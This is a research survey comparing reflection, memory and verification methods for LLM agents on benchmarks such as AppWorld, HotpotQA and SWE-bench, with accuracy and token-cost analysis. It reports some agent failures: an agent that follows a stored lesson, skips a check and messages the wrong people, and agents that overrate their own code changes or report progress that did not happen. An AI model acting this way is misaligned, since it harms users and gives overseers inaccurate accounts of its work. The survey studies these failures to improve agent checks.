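A lesson that can be reused in other tasks has to be more general than the location of a lamp. *RefCon* (Prathama, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from an AppWorld task about counting the songs in a music app. One lesson is to keep requesting pages of results until an empty page comes back. Another is to collect the songs in a form that ignores duplicates, because the same song can be in several playlists.

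Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, store such lessons in a growing list called a playbook. In their system, ACE, a generator attempts the task, a reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns them into short entries. An ordinary program then merges the entries into the playbook. Each entry includes counts of how often it helped and how often it misled. The ACE prompt that *AgentStream* (2026) reproduces instructs the agent to prefer entries with many helpful uses and few harmful ones.

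Zhang and colleagues keep the model from rewriting the whole playbook because such a rewrite lowered the accuracy of an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet. On AppWorld, its memory had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no memory. The team reports that their method, ACE, improved on strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and took 86.9% less time to adapt than earlier methods.

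The drawback is a long prompt. ACE is supposed to remove duplicate entries, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the current implementation keeps adding entries without pruning them effectively. The researchers had to cap the playbook at 100 entries to limit the context length.

An 18,000-token playbook would make the agent in the 50-step example read 900,000 more tokens per task, an increase of 46%. With caching, the playbook would raise the input bill by 39% if cached tokens cost a tenth of the input price, and by 32% if they cost a fortieth. The increase would be smaller if the next task began soon enough to reuse the cached playbook. Every lesson would still add to the bill at every step, including lessons irrelevant to the task.

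### Retrieving only the relevant lessons

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this token use by adding only lessons from similar past tasks to the prompt. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without knowing the right answer. The agent then writes lessons from both successes and failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice.

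The team tested this on WebArena's imitation websites:

| Model | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank | Steps without memory | Steps with ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 | 7.3 |

Memories that held raw trajectories did worse, raising the success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash only to 42.1%. This fits the HotpotQA result that a lesson helps more than the trajectory it comes from.

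Fewer steps also mean fewer tokens. With the prompt and step sizes from the earlier example, going from 9.7 steps to 8.3 would cut the input by about a quarter, or 20,000 tokens. That would offset roughly 2,500 tokens of lessons in each prompt, but not the extra calls that judge the attempt and write the lessons. Whether this kind of memory saves tokens overall therefore depends on how much of each trajectory goes into those calls.

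### When stored lessons do harm

A wrong lesson in Reflexion can spoil the next attempt at one task. A wrong lesson in a shared memory can spoil many tasks. Prathama and colleagues found that this risk can outweigh the benefits. They tested several memories on AppWorld with three models. Except in the last row, the agents never learned whether their answers were right. The percentages of tasks solved were:

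| Method | GLM-4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 63.8 | 73.7 | 18.7 |
| ACE | 59.6 | 74.3 | 15.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 56.1 | 73.1 | 14.0 |
| RefCon | 74.3 | 79.5 | 19.9 |
| ACE with known answers | 78.0 | 80.1 | 18.1 |

With GLM-4.6, ACE went from worse than no memory to the best score in the column when it was given the right answers. Zhang and colleagues had reported gains on AppWorld without known answers, using only feedback from running the agent's code. Their model was different, and Prathama and colleagues tested only 57 tasks. Still, the new result suggests that an agent can't always tell a good attempt from a bad one, and that it stores bad advice when it misjudges an attempt.

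One task was to message the siblings and roommates who had no Venmo account. The agent's memory contained advice to go ahead with the main task if an optional check proved unreliable, because delivering the message mattered more than perfect filtering. The agent had trouble identifying who had an account and sent the message to everyone.

RefCon tries to produce better lessons by having the agent attempt each task three times, improving on its previous attempt each time. A model then compares all three attempts to find the decisions that made a difference. On the Venmo task, the resulting memory included advice to match email addresses exactly, since the app's search could return other people. The agent matched the addresses in the search results and contacted the right people.

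RefCon's 74.3% with GLM-4.6 comes from the third attempt at each task. On the first attempt, the agent solved 69.6%, which is the fairer figure to compare with ReAct's 63.8%. Lessons from three attempts also helped with other memory formats, raising first-attempt success from 59.6% to 68.4% with ACE's and from 56.1% to 70.8% with ReasoningBank's. Better evidence for the lessons therefore mattered more than how the agent stored them.

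These gains require more tokens. The tests with ACE's memory used between 4.5 and 4.74 million prompt tokens, because ACE puts every stored lesson into the prompt. Tests with more selective memories used between 2.5 and 3.8 million. Prathama and colleagues report that RefCon used 0.17 to 1.18 million more tokens than simply refining each attempt, which itself uses far more than trying once. They describe this increase as at most 3%, but 1.18 million is about a quarter of even the largest total.

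The small Qwen model gained almost nothing from any memory method, just as StarChat-beta gained nothing from Reflexion. On a second test of tool use, the Qwen model's score fell from 53.3% to 37.3% with ReasoningBank and to 50.7% with RefCon.

AppWorld also favours memory because its tasks come in groups of three that differ only in their details. SWE-bench tasks have less in common, but the gain was about the same. On a selection of 50, RefCon's first attempts solved 57.3%, compared with 50.7% for ReAct.

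### Training on repaired failures

Stored lessons take up space in the prompt, which training can avoid by putting their content into the model's weights. The credit assignment problem that led to Reflexion is also the main argument for training on reflections. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) adds that when every attempt in a group fails, reinforcement learning can't learn from their identical scores, but the attempts may still contain useful evidence.

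An early approach used reflection only to produce training data. In *Re-ReST* (2024), Dou, Yang and colleagues had a second model, the reflector, read each failed attempt and the feedback on it, then write a corrected version. If the corrected version succeeded, they added it to the training data along with the agent's own successes. After training, the agent ran without reflections or retries, so the method added no tokens at run time.

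On ALFWorld, an agent based on a small Llama 2 model solved 8.9% of tasks before training. Training on its own successes raised this to 37.3%, and adding the repaired failures raised it to 51.4%. The agent alone had succeeded on only 11.2% of the training tasks, and the reflector raised that share to 48.0%. The repairs helped less on HotpotQA, where the agent already had more successes to learn from. Its score there rose from 20.0% before training to 27.6% after training on successes, and to 29.6% with the repairs.

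### A model that suggests possible mistakes

Other researchers train a model to write the reflections. In *ParamMem*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that a Reflexion agent tends to write much the same reflection after every failure. Across five test sets, methods with more varied reflections tended to solve more tasks, with an average correlation of 0.76.

ParamAgent's remedy is a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on thousands of examples. The model lists mistakes that a solver might make on a programming or mathematics problem, and it breaks a question that requires several facts into parts. The agent reads a new version of this advice before each attempt, along with its own reflections. All methods could make up to five attempts.

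The table gives the accuracy and total token use on 164 HumanEval problems and 300 HotpotQA questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the actor.

| Test and method | Accuracy | Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, single attempt | 59.2% | 37,000 | 14,000 | 525 |
| HumanEval, Reflexion | 76.2% | 348,000 | 74,000 | 3,400 |
| HumanEval, ParamAgent | 82.9% | 815,000 | 163,000 | 7,200 |
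| HotpotQA, single attempt | 57.7% | 164,000 | 2,000 | 960 |
| HotpotQA, Reflexion | 71.3% | 703,000 | 69,000 | 3,600 |
| HotpotQA, ParamAgent | 78.3% | 3,650,000 | 128,000 | 16,100 |

Going from a single attempt to Reflexion took about 13,000 tokens per additional HumanEval problem solved, while going from Reflexion to ParamAgent took about 51,000. On HotpotQA, the corresponding figures were 15,000 and 143,000. The tokens were cheap because the model is small. The most expensive run, ParamAgent on all 300 questions, cost 68 cents.

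The gains were less consistent with larger actor models. On HotpotQA, ParamAgent beat Reflexion by less than two points with Llama 3.1 70B and lost by about the same margin with Qwen2.5 72B, while using more than twice as many prompt tokens. A version that also retrieved records of solved problems beat Reflexion with both models but used even more tokens.

Yao and colleagues also examined programming problems that ParamAgent solved and Reflexion didn't. They found that reflections often missed the real error and led the agent away from a correct program. In one case, the Reflexion agent never managed to write a correct function for finding the difference between two lists. After one failure, it blamed the conversion of a set into a list. After others, it decided that its program returned all the elements of both lists, or that it lost their order.

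On the same problem, ParamAgent's reflections covered empty lists, lost order, duplicates, wrong data types and identical lists. Several were irrelevant, but the agent then wrote a correct program. The researchers argue that varied reflections help because at least one is more likely to be right. If so, the method works partly by searching through possible diagnoses, which would explain why it needs so many tokens.

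### Training the agent to recover during the task

A Reflexion agent reflects only after a trial has ended. Dong, Yang and colleagues (*Agent-Reflex*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to notice and correct mistakes while it is still working. They built 557 simulated environments based on real software tools and made the tools fail at random, with error types collected from 24,510 real error messages. Nine models attempted the tasks. The team then compared successes with failures on the same task and extracted 1,170 lessons about recovering from errors.

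They then returned to the point where an attempt had gone wrong, put the relevant lesson into the prompt and let the model continue. If it succeeded, they deleted the lesson from the prompt and trained the model on what it had done, so that it learned to make the correction without reading the lesson. Other examples taught it to start again with a better plan or to respond to a user's correction. They then trained the model using reinforcement learning with unreliable tools.

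Across five sets of tool-use tasks, the original model averaged 40.2, the same model with Reflexion 44.7, and the trained model 58.6. On VitaBench, the set covering deliveries, shops and travel, Reflexion lowered the score from 11.4 to 6.8, while training raised it to 17.5. When the researchers disrupted the tools' results or the users' messages, the original model scored 12.3 overall, the model with Reflexion 13.7, and the trained model 29.1.

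Only part of this improvement came from reflection. Agent-World, a method that trains the same base model in many simulated environments without these recovery lessons, scored 53.6 on the five sets, so most of the gain over the original model is possible without them. Removing the examples of recovery from the model's own errors also lowered Agent-Reflex's score on the disrupted customer service tasks by only 4.6 points, from 45.9 to 41.3. The trained agent has no lessons to reread at run time, but each correction still takes steps, and therefore tokens.

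## Who decides that an attempt failed: tests, known answers and the agent's own judgement

A Reflexion agent writes a lesson and tries again only when its evaluator reports a failure, so it submits any wrong answer the evaluator accepts. When the evaluator rejects a right answer, the agent retries a task it had already solved and may produce a worse answer.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts. A false alarm is a right answer that it sends back. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at 10,000 tokens each and gets 60 right. It retries each rejected task once and submits the second answer. A retry fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones, because an agent that reads that its answer was wrong will often change it. Leaving out the tokens for judging and for writing lessons, the results are:

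| Evaluator | Right answers | Attempts | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no retries | 60 | 100 | 16,700 |
| Perfect | 72 | 140 | 19,400 |
| Misses half of the wrong answers | 66 | 120 | 18,200 |
| Sends back half of the right answers | 66 | 170 | 25,800 |
| Makes both errors | 60 | 150 | 25,000 |
| Sends back everything | 60 | 200 | 33,300 |

In this example, misses and false alarms lose the same number of right answers, but false alarms also use more tokens. An evaluator that makes both errors half the time is no better than a coin toss, and the agent ends with as many right answers as it started with after using 50% more tokens.

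More generally, let a be the share of first answers that are right, m the share of wrong answers that the evaluator misses, and f the share of right answers that it sends back. If a retry fixes a share r of wrong answers and spoils a share h of right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)·(1 − m)·r − a·f·h.

The losses grow with a, so false alarms do more damage to a better agent. If the agent in the example got 90 tasks right at first, an evaluator that caught every mistake but rejected a fifth of the right answers would lower its score to 89.4. Missed mistakes can only reduce the gain, but they are permanent, because an accepted answer leaves the loop and further trials can't correct it.

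### Tests that the agent writes itself

Reflexion's programming agent evaluated its programs with up to six unit tests that it wrote itself. Shinn and colleagues compared the results with those from the benchmarks' own tests. On HumanEval in Python, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong. On MBPP, where Reflexion did worse than plain GPT-4, the figure was 16.3%.

The agent's tests also failed many correct programs. Of the programs they rejected, 40% were correct on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. The test results were still informative on HumanEval, where a program that passed was almost certainly correct and one that failed was probably wrong. On MBPP, a program was probably correct whether it passed or failed.

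Misses alone can't explain why Reflexion scored below the plain model on MBPP, though Shinn and colleagues attribute the low score to them. When the agent accepts its first program, it submits what the plain model would have submitted. Unless the drop is due to chance, false alarms must have contributed, because they led the agent to break correct programs by revising them. Shinn and colleagues prefer false alarms to misses because the agent may notice that a test is wrong and keep its program. That preference is reasonable on HumanEval, but on MBPP more than half of the rejected programs were already correct.

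On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust, the researchers also tried reflection without tests. GPT-4 solved 52%, compared with 60% in a single attempt and 68% with both tests and reflection. Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was finished, so it kept editing until it ran out of rounds and damaged some programs that had worked. This is the case in the last row of the table above, where the evaluator sends back every attempt. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four programs, so it is weak evidence of how often the loop fails this way.

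### Grading against the known answer

The evaluator in the HotpotQA trials was an answer key, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have. The key never accepts a wrong answer, and it rejects a right one only when the wording differs. The agent stops as soon as the key accepts its answer, so further attempts can't lower the score.

In the household tasks, the game signalled when a task was complete, so the agent never retried one it had finished. The rule about repeated actions only determined when the agent gave up on an attempt.

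Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much depends on the answer key. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again in the light of the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, the process stopped once the answer matched the key. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The percentages of right answers were:

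| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the answer key, every score fell, even though the model made five calls per question instead of one. The largest drop was on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options often look relevant. Asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems was apparently enough to make it choose another option. On a multiple-choice test, the gain with the key is also partly automatic, because a model that learns its choice was wrong has one fewer option to consider.

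Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right. They name Reflexion among the methods whose reported gains relied on known answers. That criticism applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA results but not its HumanEval results, where the agent could check its code only against tests it had written itself.

### Whether reasoning models find their own mistakes

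Models trained to reason often stop partway through a problem to check a step, so the 2023 result might no longer hold. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without reasoning training could notice errors planted in their reasoning and repair them before finishing the same response. Reviewing a finished answer has proved harder.

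Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets them all, as judged by GPT-4.1. The models could revise their answers four times. In one setting they got no feedback, and in the other they learned which requirements they had failed. The pass rates of some reasoning models were:

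| Model | First answer | Final answer, no feedback | Final answer, told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

Unlike GPT-3.5, these models didn't make their answers much worse, but they hardly improved them either. The scores in the last column are higher than ordinary feedback would produce, because naming a failed requirement can give away part of the answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the whole checklist but not which items it had failed, it reached 75.8%. Its main difficulty without the checklist was therefore knowing what to look for, rather than repairing the answer.

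DeepSeek-R1 also wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens in later rounds than for its first answers, and its later reasoning contained far fewer signs of checking. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model keeps going over points it has already dealt with. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) similarly found that adding self-correction methods to DeepSeek-V3 brought minimal gains and took more computation.

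Two studies used riddles to measure directly how well models judge their own answers. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 39% of a set of Indian riddles correctly and then judged its own answers. It confirmed every right answer but recognised only 4.3% of the wrong ones, so a retry loop that relied on its judgement would almost never retry. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B identified 17.3% of its own flawed solutions but 44.1% of another model's.

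### Why a small harm rate can cancel the gains

A strong model has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, examined this with 29 open models, including some trained to reason. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer without any outside information. Because every answer goes back for revision, the formula above reduces to

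change in accuracy = (1 − a)·r − a·h.

The change is zero when a = r / (r + h). Above that starting accuracy, revising every answer does more harm than good.

On GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 first answered 1,049 of 1,319 questions (80%) correctly. Revision fixed 48% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 points. At those rates, fixed and spoiled answers would cancel out at a starting accuracy of 92%. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, revision fixed 27% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 2.5% of the right ones, so the two would cancel out at 91.5%. But the model started at 92.5% and had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Revision fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31, which lowered its accuracy slightly.

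One caveat to the Phi result is that a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens cut off about half of the model's first attempts. Across the full set of models, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal inference. On the reading questions, when Zhang's request pressed harder for a change, the number of correct answers spoiled rose by more than the number of wrong answers fixed.

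Thinking for longer before the first answer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines 80 cases in which a reasoning model got a competition problem right with a smaller token budget and wrong with a larger one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the right answer during its reasoning. On one counting problem, it found the correct answer, 220, within 4,000 tokens. With 8,000, it flagged some cases as possibly counted twice and changed the answer to 198.

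### Answers that are easy to check

The best evidence for self-correction comes from tasks where checking is much easier than solving. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes one such task, a logic problem called SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the list.

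A second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% on SAT and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Across five models, it turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the SAT problems, but on up to 13.25% of the problems in the other question sets. On expert-level exam questions, a second pass by Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and made 9.3% wrong, for a gain of about one point.

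Stav and colleagues also had two models rate how easy the answers were to check in each part of a large reasoning test. Self-correction tended to help more in the parts with higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.65. This limits the 2023 result rather than contradicting it. A model can evaluate its own work well if the task contains a list of conditions to check, much as tests check a program. The experiment doesn't establish that self-correction is the best use of the tokens, because it includes no comparison with simply trying again.

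### Agents grading their own work

An agent that has edited several files is in a worse position to judge its own work than a model checking a list of logical conditions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could read the code but not run it.

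| Model | Actual success | Estimate, ordinary review | Chance of ranking a good change above a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The last column matters most for a retry loop. These estimates barely separated good changes from bad ones, and a coin toss would rank them correctly 50% of the time. If the only problem were overconfidence, a developer could fix it by requiring a higher estimate before accepting a change, but a higher threshold helps little when good and bad changes get similar estimates.

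The team then told the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating how likely each change was to be right. The share of failed changes that got an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% with an ordinary review to 45% with the search for bugs. A scaffold that accepted every change rated 70% or higher would therefore accept substantially fewer failed ones. One incorrect change added a field to the list of data that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer rated it 85% likely to be right. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the website's response, and rated the change 25% likely to be right.

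The search for bugs cost $0.52 per change, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search lowered the estimates for good and bad changes by about the same amount, so it missed fewer bad changes only by wrongly flagging more good ones. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered the estimates for bad changes more than for good ones, though with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

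Using another model as the judge doesn't reliably fix this either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's changes higher than its own. Every combination Kaddour and colleagues tried was overconfident.

Agents also misjudge tasks that are still under way. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in simulated homes where actions sometimes failed without an error message. An agent asked to put a key on a table, for example, might drop the key on the way. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and overlooked the loss of earlier progress. They overestimated their progress more later in a task.

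### Checking before an action that can't be undone

Reflexion judges an attempt after it has ended and then resets the environment. If the agent has already paid the wrong person, a correct verdict and a good lesson can't prevent that payment. To prevent it, an evaluator would have to check the action before the agent takes it.

At that point, recovering from a false alarm about a payment takes only a few queries and a new draft, whereas missing a real error means losing the payment.

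*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to a ReAct agent. The agent can read data as usual, but the scaffold holds back any proposed action that would change something. A second agent, the checker, reads the record and the proposed action, makes read-only queries of its own if needed, and approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the scaffold gives the main agent the evidence but not the checker's opinion, and the main agent proposes a new action.

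One example is a request to order the items on an emailed checklist when the shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. The agent will buy those too unless it first checks the cart and removes them. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed AppWorld attempts by GPT-5-mini. Eleven failed mainly because the agent acted without information it could have looked up, and another ten failed mainly because it ignored information already in its record.

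With GPT-5-mini, ACCORD raised success on AppWorld's harder tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. Most of that gain came from two added instructions, to explore the apps first and to read content instead of guessing it, which raised success to 60.4% without the checker. On the standard tasks, the instructions raised success from 63.7% to 72.0%, and the checker raised it to 78.0%.

Having the model criticise its own proposed actions without looking anything up lowered success slightly, to 60.1% on the standard tasks and 40.1% on the harder ones. The critic often rejected actions because of wrong assumptions about the apps. An agent that reflected on errors and retried, as Reflexion does, solved only 43.5% of the standard tasks, but it also wrote its code differently, so reflection may not be the cause of the lower score.

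### Looking for evidence against the action

A wrong action can pass every check that looks for support. Oh and colleagues give the example of splitting a dinner bill among the people who attended. The bill and the guest list can both be correct, and the split still wrong, because one guest cancelled by message. Their method, BlackSwan, has the agent look for evidence that a proposed change is wrong. It has three steps:

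1. Expect: the agent states what the change should accomplish.
2. Suspect: it lists up to five specific ways in which the change could be wrong, before it looks at anything new.
3. Test: it makes read-only queries and marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle in advance.

If the agent confirms any suspicion, the scaffold blocks the change and the agent writes a new version, which goes through the same steps.

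In one AppWorld task, several coworkers had cancelled meetings by email, and the user wanted the matching phone alarms disabled. An agent with ACCORD and an agent with BlackSwan both searched for "cancel meeting", found two emails and proposed deleting an alarm. Both checks caught this first mistake, since the user had asked to disable the alarms, not delete them. ACCORD's checker then searched for "cancel" to find further cancellations, found the same two emails and approved the result.

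The BlackSwan agent suspected that someone might have used other words. It searched for phrases such as "cannot make" and found a third email titled "Skip this time?". It disabled all three alarms, which was the correct result.

On AppWorld's harder tasks, BlackSwan solved 84.7% with Qwen3.5-27B in thinking mode, compared with 58.4% for ReAct and 63.5% for ACCORD. The ACCORD score comes from a version that Oh and colleagues had to rebuild from its description. ACCORD's developers reported 69.8% with the same model, still well below BlackSwan's score.

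The team also tested the two main ideas separately, with thinking off. When the agent didn't write its doubts down before testing them, looking for evidence against the action made no difference. It solved 72.7% of the tasks, compared with 72.6% when it looked for support. Writing the doubts down first raised these figures to 81.6% and 76.0%, respectively. A likely reason is that an agent that raises doubts while it investigates tends to raise those it can easily dismiss.

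The two checks also differed when the agent declared a task finished, which was the last chance to catch an omission. In tasks that ended in failure, BlackSwan had objected to the declaration 20.7% of the time and ACCORD 1.8%. In tasks that ended in success, the figures were 2.9% and 4.1%, though some of those objections may have helped the agent succeed. BlackSwan's final check therefore let most failures through, but ACCORD's did not help distinguish failures from successes at all. ACCORD's checker has instructions to approve an action when in doubt.

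### What the checks cost

The table gives the cost of each method on the harder tasks, with Qwen3.5-27B. The last column divides the cost by the success rate.

| Method | Solved | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, thinking | 58.4% | 3,600 | $0.047 | $0.08 |
| ACCORD, thinking | 63.5% | 10,500 | $0.130 | $0.20 |
| BlackSwan, thinking | 84.7% | 22,900 | $0.447 | $0.53 |
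| ReAct, no thinking | 48.0% | 2,200 | $0.044 | $0.09 |
| BlackSwan, no thinking | 81.5% | 7,300 | $0.366 | $0.45 |

With thinking on, BlackSwan wrote 6.4 times as many tokens as ReAct and cost 9.4 times as much. ACCORD wrote 2.9 times as many and cost 2.7 times as much. BlackSwan's cost rose faster than its output because each query and verdict makes the model reread the record. At the prices used, the figures imply that BlackSwan read about 2.1 million input tokens per task, compared with about 210,000 for ReAct. Oh and colleagues priced all input tokens at the full rate, so caching would reduce the dollar amounts.

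Turning thinking off cut BlackSwan's output by two thirds but lowered its success rate by only three percentage points. Its success rate without thinking was still 23 points higher than ReAct's with thinking. On these tasks, tokens spent looking things up helped much more than tokens spent on further reasoning.

Compared with ReAct in thinking mode, each additional solved task cost about $1.50. That is worth spending to prevent a wrong payment, but not when the user can simply ask again. With GLM-5.3-Flash, which already solved 77.5% of the tasks with ReAct, BlackSwan reached 83.5% at nearly nine times the cost, or about $5.40 per additional task at the same token prices. This comparison is based on a single run. In ALFWorld, ReAct with a current model already solved 98.8% of the tasks, which left almost no room for improvement.

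This kind of check examines the changes an agent proposes, so until the agent declares the task finished, it has little chance of noticing a change the agent never thought of. BlackSwan still left about 16 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 25 for ACCORD. No query can settle an ambiguous user request, so the same doubt may return with every new draft. The scaffold allows three new drafts per step and then carries out the last one even if the check has blocked it. For a payment or a deletion, a developer would do better to have the scaffold stop and ask the user instead.

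## Reflection compared with other uses of the same tokens

When a Reflexion agent retries a task, most of the extra tokens go into the new attempt and only a few into the written reflection on the failed one. A developer could instead use those tokens to run several independent attempts and take a vote, have the model reread its first answer, or call a stronger model. Reflection is worth the extra tokens only if it does better than these alternatives.

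### The cost of a retry

Suppose each trial costs C tokens and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier trials, and a perfect evaluator stops the agent as soon as it succeeds. The agent always runs the first trial. It runs the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)^2, and so on. With a cap of K trials, the expected cost is

C·(1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(K−1)) = C·(1 − (1 − p)^K) / p.

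Suppose each trial uses C tokens and succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier trials, and the agent stops at its first success or after K trials. It solves a task with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K and uses an average of C/p tokens per correct answer, whatever the value of K. With p = 0.4 and K = 7, the agent solves 97% of its tasks and uses an average of 2.4C tokens per task, or 2.5C per correct answer. If failures really were independent, a seventh trial would be as good a use of tokens as the first.

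In practice, failures cluster on certain tasks. Take 100 tasks, of which the agent always solves 30, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 50. It still succeeds on 40% of first attempts, but retries are now much less productive:

| Trial | Tasks attempted | Newly solved | Attempts per newly solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 55 | 2.5 | 22 |
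| 4 | 52.5 | 1.25 | 42 |
| 7 | 50.3 | 0.16 | 322 |

Seven trials now use 4.2C per task and solve just under half of the tasks. Each additional success takes about 32 extra attempts on average. The second trial produces half of the total gain with about a fifth of the extra attempts.

If writing and rereading a lesson adds a fraction e to the tokens a trial uses, the lesson is worth adding when it raises the next trial's chance of success from p to more than (1 + e)·p. In the earlier 50-step example, e was about 4%, so a lesson would only have to raise a 10% chance to just over 10.4%. Short attempts need a proportionally larger increase, because reading the record once to write the lesson is a larger share of the work. A lesson can easily be worth adding even when the retry itself is a poor use of tokens.

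### Five methods with one model

Simhadri measured these alternatives side by side, in a comparison published in July 2026. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking mode off, on 500 HotpotQA questions, 500 FEVER claims and 1,015 GSM8K problems, with three random seeds. An attempt could take up to seven tool steps. For GSM8K, the only tool was a calculator. The methods were:

- ReAct, with a single attempt.
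- Revision, in which one more model call reads the finished attempt and rewrites the answer if it finds a mistake. It can use only the evidence already in the record.
- Majority voting, which runs three ReAct attempts and takes the most common answer.
- Synthesis, which also runs three attempts but has a model read all of them and write the final answer.
- Reflexion, with up to seven trials and a written plan after each failure.

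The table gives ReAct's accuracy and tokens per task, then each method's gain in percentage points and its token use as a multiple of ReAct's.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3%, 9,162 tokens | 62.2%, 3,508 tokens | 75.7%, 3,720 tokens |
| Revision | +0.9, 1.35× | +1.5, 1.71× | +10.2, 1.28× |
| Majority voting | +6.1, 3.04× | +1.1, 3.07× | +3.5, 3.07× |
| Synthesis | +4.4, 3.86× | +4.5, 4.29× | +12.0, 3.75× |
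| Reflexion | +7.7, 5.08× | +16.2, 5.34× | +9.0, 1.53× |

Dividing the extra tokens per task by the gain in accuracy gives the tokens per extra correct answer:

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 360,000 | 166,000 | 10,000 |
| Majority voting | 306,000 | 659,000 | 220,000 |
| Synthesis | 596,000 | 256,000 | 85,000 |
| Reflexion | 486,000 | 94,000 | 22,000 |

On HotpotQA, a single ReAct attempt used about 24,000 tokens per correct answer, so each correct answer that Reflexion added took about 20 times as many. Simhadri writes that voting and synthesis used even more tokens than Reflexion on this set, but the reported totals are lower: 27,846 tokens per question for voting and 35,398 for synthesis, compared with 46,567 for Reflexion. Reflexion scored 1.6 points higher than voting and used about 1.2 million more tokens per extra correct answer. That gain is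 uncertain because voting's score had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across the three seeds. Revision gained so little on HotpotQA that its figure in the second table is almost meaningless.

The order was quite different on GSM8K, where revision beat Reflexion with fewer tokens and no new attempt. Simhadri's explanation is that a mathematics attempt usually contains everything needed to find the mistake. A failed search may never have found the necessary fact, in which case rereading the record can't supply it.

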